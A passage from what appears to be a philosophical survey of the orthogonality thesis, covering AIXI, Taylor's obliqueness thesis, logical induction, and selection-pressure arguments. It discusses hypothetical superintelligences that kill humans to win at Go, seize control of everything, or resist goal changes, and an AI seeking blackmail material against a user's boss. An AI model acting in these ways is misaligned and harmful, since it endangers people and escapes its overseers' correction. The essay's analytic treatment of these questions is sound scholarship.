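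They accept both premises but think "intelligence" means something different in each, in which case the conclusion doesn't follow. In the premise about superintelligence, it means general intelligence, the kind humans have, but more of it. In the premise about goals, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to given ends.

Using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout doesn't seem to help. A chess program with purely instrumental intelligence knows nothing outside the board, so it is no threat to anyone. To become dangerous, it would have to step back from the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if somebody turns it off. But people who can step back from a game can also ask whether winning matters, and an adult playing chess with a small child may decide to lose.

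Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. According to the usual argument for AI risk, it could work out that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but it could not think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They think it is arbitrary to allow the first thought but not the second.

AIXI shows one reason an agent can take the widest possible view of the means to its goal and still never question the goal. Its hypotheses cover anything that might affect its percepts. When it plays a board game, these can include power cables, bank accounts and its opponent's moods. It doesn't need a different kind of intelligence to think about them, only hypotheses that extend beyond the board. Its utility function is separate from these hypotheses. AIXI uses it to score possible futures and never tries to find out whether it is correct.

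This answers the charge that no single notion of intelligence could serve both purposes, but it doesn't show that a real superintelligence would resemble AIXI in this way. Müller and Cannon know that AIXI can't revise its reward function, but they are thinking of a machine that can reflect on its goals, as humans can.

Häggström replies on behalf of such a machine by distinguishing between being able to consider a statement and being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider whether the Moon is made of green cheese, but it won't conclude that this is true. It can also consider whether killing all humans has negative utility. If "utility" means the number of Go games it wins, and the killing wouldn't affect that number, the statement is false. If "utility" means something like pleasure minus suffering, the machine can see that the statement is true and still have no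 reason to care.

Like Gandhi with the pill, the machine would judge any change of goal by the goal it already has. Häggström therefore expects that superintelligent agents could reflect on their final goals but would rarely change them, and then mostly in response to threats and bargains.

Müller and Cannon can point out that humans do revise their goals after thinking about them. Häggström suggests that this is because humans are unsure what their final goals are, or have none, rather than because they are more intelligent than a single-minded machine. This explanation is plausible but hard to test. People may do well in unfamiliar situations partly because they can reconsider what they want. AIXI can't help settle the question, because it begins with a complete goal and has no need to reconsider it.

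### Goals that change with intelligence

There are possibilities between the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order. Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, pictures an agent's goal as a point that may move as the agent reflects. The point can settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, and always settles in the same place if the Tall Order is right. There might instead be a limited number of places where it can settle, in which case a builder could choose among them by choosing where the goal starts.

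Jessica Taylor, one of the inventors of reflective oracles, defends an intermediate view that she calls the obliqueness thesis. It holds that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's goals but doesn't lead all agents to the same ones. On her view, an agent can't be neatly divided into beliefs that improve with thought and goals that don't change with it. She guesses that the truth is much nearer to convergence than to orthogonality, though she says it is unclear what such a guess would measure.

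Taylor objects to using ideal agents as evidence. The orthogonality thesis is supposed to apply to more or less any level of intelligence, but maximising expected utility in a complicated world takes far more computation than any real agent can do. An argument that begins with an expected utility maximiser therefore assumes enormous intelligence.

Less intelligent agents often have preferences that no utility function can represent. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay a penny to exchange any drink for one she prefers. She starts with tea, pays a penny for juice, another for coffee, and another for tea. She is three pence poorer and has the drink she started with. A more intelligent agent would notice the pattern and change its preferences. Taylor concludes that more intelligent agents have more consistent preferences, so intelligence and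 preferences can't vary independently.

This is a good objection to the literal claim about every level of intelligence, but Armstrong had already given up that claim. He defends only the claim that *highly* intelligent agents could have more or less any goal, because one can always make an agent less capable. A reader of Taylor's essay replied similarly that arbitrarily intelligent agents should still be able to have any consistent utility function, provided the function is defined over a reasonably accurate picture of the world, so the paperclip maximiser remains possible.

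### Exchanging beliefs for utilities

Taylor next argues that beliefs and utilities are partly interchangeable. Suppose Anna and Beth are each deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk. Anna thinks the probability of rain is 1/2. Beth thinks it is 2/3, but she cares only half as much as Anna about what happens if it rains.

| Walker and choice | Utility if it rains | Utility if it stays dry | Expected utility |
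|---|---|---|---|
| Anna takes the umbrella | 6 | 4 | ½ × 6 + ½ × 4 = 5 |
| Anna leaves it at home | 0 | 8 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 8 = 4 |
| Beth takes the umbrella | 3 | 4 | ⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 4 = 10/3 |
| Beth leaves it at home | 0 | 8 | ⅔ × 0 + ⅓ × 8 = 8/3 |

Both take the umbrella. Beth's expected utilities are exactly two-thirds of Anna's, so the two would agree about any other choice with utilities related in this way. In general, let $P(w)$ be the probability of world $w$ and $U(a,w)$ the utility of action $a$ in that world. Multiply each probability by a positive number $k(w)$, divide by a constant $c$ so that the probabilities add up to 1, and divide each utility by $k(w)$. The factors cancel:

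$$\sum_w \frac{P(w)\,k(w)}{c}\cdot\frac{U(a,w)}{k(w)} = \frac1c\sum_w P(w)\,U(a,w).$$

Every action's value changes by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. The walkers would still agree after seeing a weather forecast, as long as they interpreted it the same way.

Taylor argues from this that orthogonality is unlikely to be true of goals. Hardly anyone thinks that beliefs are independent of intelligence, and the same behaviour can come from many combinations of beliefs and goals. She adds that Yudkowsky's story about aliens who pay for paperclips relies on this exchange between beliefs and goals, since it helps readers imagine wanting paperclips by giving them an unusual belief about what paperclips will bring.

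The exchange does show that observers can't always work out an agent's goal from its behaviour, but it doesn't prevent a builder from choosing the goal. Suppose someone gives both walkers the same new utility function, which awards 2 for having an umbrella in the rain, 3 for leaving it at home on a dry day, and 0 otherwise. For Anna, taking the umbrella is now worth 1 and leaving it is worth 1.5, so she leaves it. For Beth, taking it is worth 4/3 and leaving it is worth 1, so she takes it. They now act differently because their beliefs about the chance of rain were different all along.

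In a machine with a separate world model and utility function, the division between them is real even when the machine's behaviour doesn't reveal it. Taylor considers this argument weaker than her first. To seriously challenge orthogonality with it, she needs a reason to think that a capable machine with limited computing power couldn't have these separate parts.

### Thinking about unproved statements

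She looks for one in logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues developed it in 2016. The method runs a simulated market in which programs bet on statements, and it uses the market prices as probabilities. A theorem prover gradually settles the bets. A computer could run the method in principle, but it is far too slow to be practical.

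As the market continues, the price of a provable statement approaches 1 and the price of a disprovable one approaches 0. Some statements are undecidable, meaning the system can neither prove nor disprove them. Two markets can settle on different prices for these statements, so more thought doesn't bring all reasoners to the same opinions. But a reasoner usually can't tell in advance which statements are undecidable, and the prices of undecidable statements also change as the market makes them consistent with one another.

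If a builder adds a symbol for utility to this system, along with statements about how much various outcomes are worth, the prices of those statements will also change as the market runs. Taylor concludes that logical induction has no separate part that behaves like a fixed goal. She thinks this matters because she regards logical induction as one of the best existing models of reasoning with limited computing power.

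Some of this change is harmless. Suppose a paperclip maximiser has to solve a difficult equation to find out whether a factory will make 1,000 or 2,000 paperclips a day. Solving it changes the agent's estimate of the factory's value, but the agent still wants paperclips. Orthogonality is at risk only if reasoning changes what the agent is trying to achieve.

That could happen if the goal depended on an undecidable statement. One reply to Taylor is that how best to achieve such a goal would also be undecidable. The difficulty would then come from the goal, which the strong form of the thesis allows. This reply works for a precisely defined goal. But if the agent starts with only a rough idea of what it wants, thinking may make that idea more precise in ways nobody chose.

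Taylor's argument about ontology is of this kind. A utility function has to refer to things that exist in the agent's model, and more intelligent agents tend to have more realistic models, so goals and intelligence are correlated through the model. She suggests that paperclips seem a natural thing to want at roughly human-level intelligence, but become a less natural category as an agent's understanding of physics improves. She finds De Blanc's attempt to translate goals between models unsatisfactory and doubts that a satisfactory method exists.

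A superintelligence paid to make paperclips would also have to decide what counts as a paperclip. So by Yudkowsky's test, much of this difficulty comes from the goal of making paperclips, not from wanting them for their own sake.

A contributor to a later discussion suggested imagining a person who tries in good faith to keep making diamonds as she becomes more intelligent. She would face many hard decisions about what a diamond was, but she would still do something very different with the universe from someone who had started out wanting to write music. Translation may distort every goal without making goals more alike. Taylor would agree, since she denies that goals converge, so the remaining disagreement is about whether the distorted goal is still the same goal. The answer matters a great deal to anyone trying to preserve human values, but the weak form of the thesis requires only that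 some agent count as wanting paperclips.

### Which agents would survive?

Two works from 2026 argue that arbitrary goals would not last through the process that produces real agents. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay posted under the name lumpenspace, accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is logically possible but denies that training, competition and self-modification would be likely to produce one. Following the philosopher Nick Land, it predicts that successful agents will increasingly pursue intelligence for its own sake.

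Keeping a fixed goal takes work. As its understanding of physics changes, a paperclip maximiser has to keep translating between the physical world and its concept of a paperclip. It must also reject any improvement to itself that would change the goal. Rivals that value intelligence directly could avoid some of this work.

Even a very small disadvantage could matter in a long enough competition. Suppose two agents start out the same size, and keeping its goal makes one of them grow by a factor 0.1% smaller than its rival's at every step. After 10,000 steps it would be about 1/22,000 the size of its rival ($0.999^{10{,}000}$).

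The essay doesn't estimate the size of this disadvantage, however, and it could be close to zero. A definition of a paperclip takes up little memory. A paperclip maximiser also has as much reason as its rivals to concentrate on growth until the competition is over. An agent that values intelligence has a goal to protect too. It would have to decide what counted as intelligence each time its model of the world changed, and resist becoming an agent that wanted something else.

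*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* treats the possibility of permanent victory as the crux of the dispute. A paperclip maximiser might take control of everything and leave no rivals to outcompete it. The essay argues that keeping control would remain extremely difficult, so the maximiser would have to stay intelligent. That may be true, but it could stay intelligent and still have paperclips as its goal.

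According to the essay, it is also hard to believe that an agent could be reflective enough to conquer the world and never notice that its goal was an accident of training. A commenter replied that the agent would notice and not care. People can know that evolution produced their values and still care about the same things.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* bases its argument on the amount of computation planning requires. In a chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are $30^{60}$, or about $4\times10^{88}$, possible sequences. The real world doesn't limit the number of moves or turns in this way. An agent therefore has to ignore almost everything it could think about, and it uses its values to judge what is relevant. If a designer separated the agent's knowledge from its values, it would not know which possibilities to consider.

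According to the article, large language models avoid this problem by learning knowledge and values together from human writing. If asked to design a system for making as many paperclips as possible, such a model would not suggest using human bodies as raw material, because nothing in its training would make that a plausible answer. The article therefore concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to these models.

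No real agent could search as AIXI does, so a real agent needs a way to pick out what is relevant to its goal. But this need not include any concern for people. Programs such as AlphaZero play chess far better than humans without examining every sequence of moves, because they have learned which moves deserve attention if the aim is to win. A limited agent's skills are therefore connected to its goal, as with a driver who remembers only the way to the station, but this doesn't show that only humane goals can guide an efficient search.

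The claim about language models is also too strong. Human writing includes crime novels and accounts of wars, and a good predictor must be able to continue those. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* itself warns that an AI trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss. It proposes further training to prevent this, which would be unnecessary if knowledge from human texts always came with good values.

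Critics of the selection essay made a more general objection, which applies to both works. The orthogonality thesis, in Yudkowsky's weak and strong forms, is about the minds that a designer with a deep understanding of intelligence could build. It doesn't predict which minds would emerge from competition or from training on human texts. One critic said that competition obviously makes some goals more likely than others, and that nobody had denied it. The essay adds to the confusion by using "strong orthogonality" for a prediction about real agents, which is not what Yudkowsky means by the phrase.

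This is a fair defence of the thesis, but those who use it can't also cite the thesis as evidence that powerful AI systems will probably have bad goals.

### From possible to likely

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes this complaint at length, arguing that Bostrom's and Armstrong's papers show almost nothing about how intelligence and goals will be related in practice. A person could reject every claim on Armstrong's list of impossibilities and still expect nearly all superintelligent machines to have similar goals. Similarly, a typewriter can produce any sequence of letters, but almost everything people type on one is in a human language.

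The essay suggests several reasons why goals and intelligence might be correlated:

- Almost all developers want AI with goals that are compatible with human life, and producing it may not be much harder than producing any other kind.
- The easiest way to build a general intelligence may be to copy a human brain or imitate evolution, which would probably bring familiar motives with it.
- It may be impossible, or much harder, to model social behaviour without some genuine sense of social responsibility.
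- Developers may build AI systems that provide limited services, instead of agents that pursue goals in general.

None of these contradicts the ideal case, and the essay leaves open how likely they are. A correlation between intelligence and goals could also be bad, for instance if Bostrom is right that a paperclip maximiser would be easier to create than a machine with human-like values.

People who expect bad outcomes often appeal to the huge range of possible minds and goals, as in the comparison with a loaded die. Yudkowsky points out that there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible mind designs a million bits long. A claim that some mind has a certain property therefore has that many chances to be true.

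The number is useful for arguments about what is possible, but it can't provide a probability by itself, because developers don't choose designs at random. Armstrong says that real developers will probably aim at a narrow range of goals, and that his conclusion matters to them mainly as a warning that high intelligence won't guarantee good goals.

The warning could change a person's estimate of the risk. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 40% chance that high intelligence by itself would make any machine good. She also thinks that if it wouldn't, there is a 20% chance that developers will build a powerful machine with disastrous goals. Her estimate of the risk is 0.6 × 0.2, or 12%. If ideal agents and Armstrong's argument persuade her that intelligence alone can't make a machine good, her estimate rises to 20%. Someone who never expected intelligence to make machines good would start at 20%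 and have no reason to change. In both cases the 20% has to come from evidence about developers, their methods and the machines they build.
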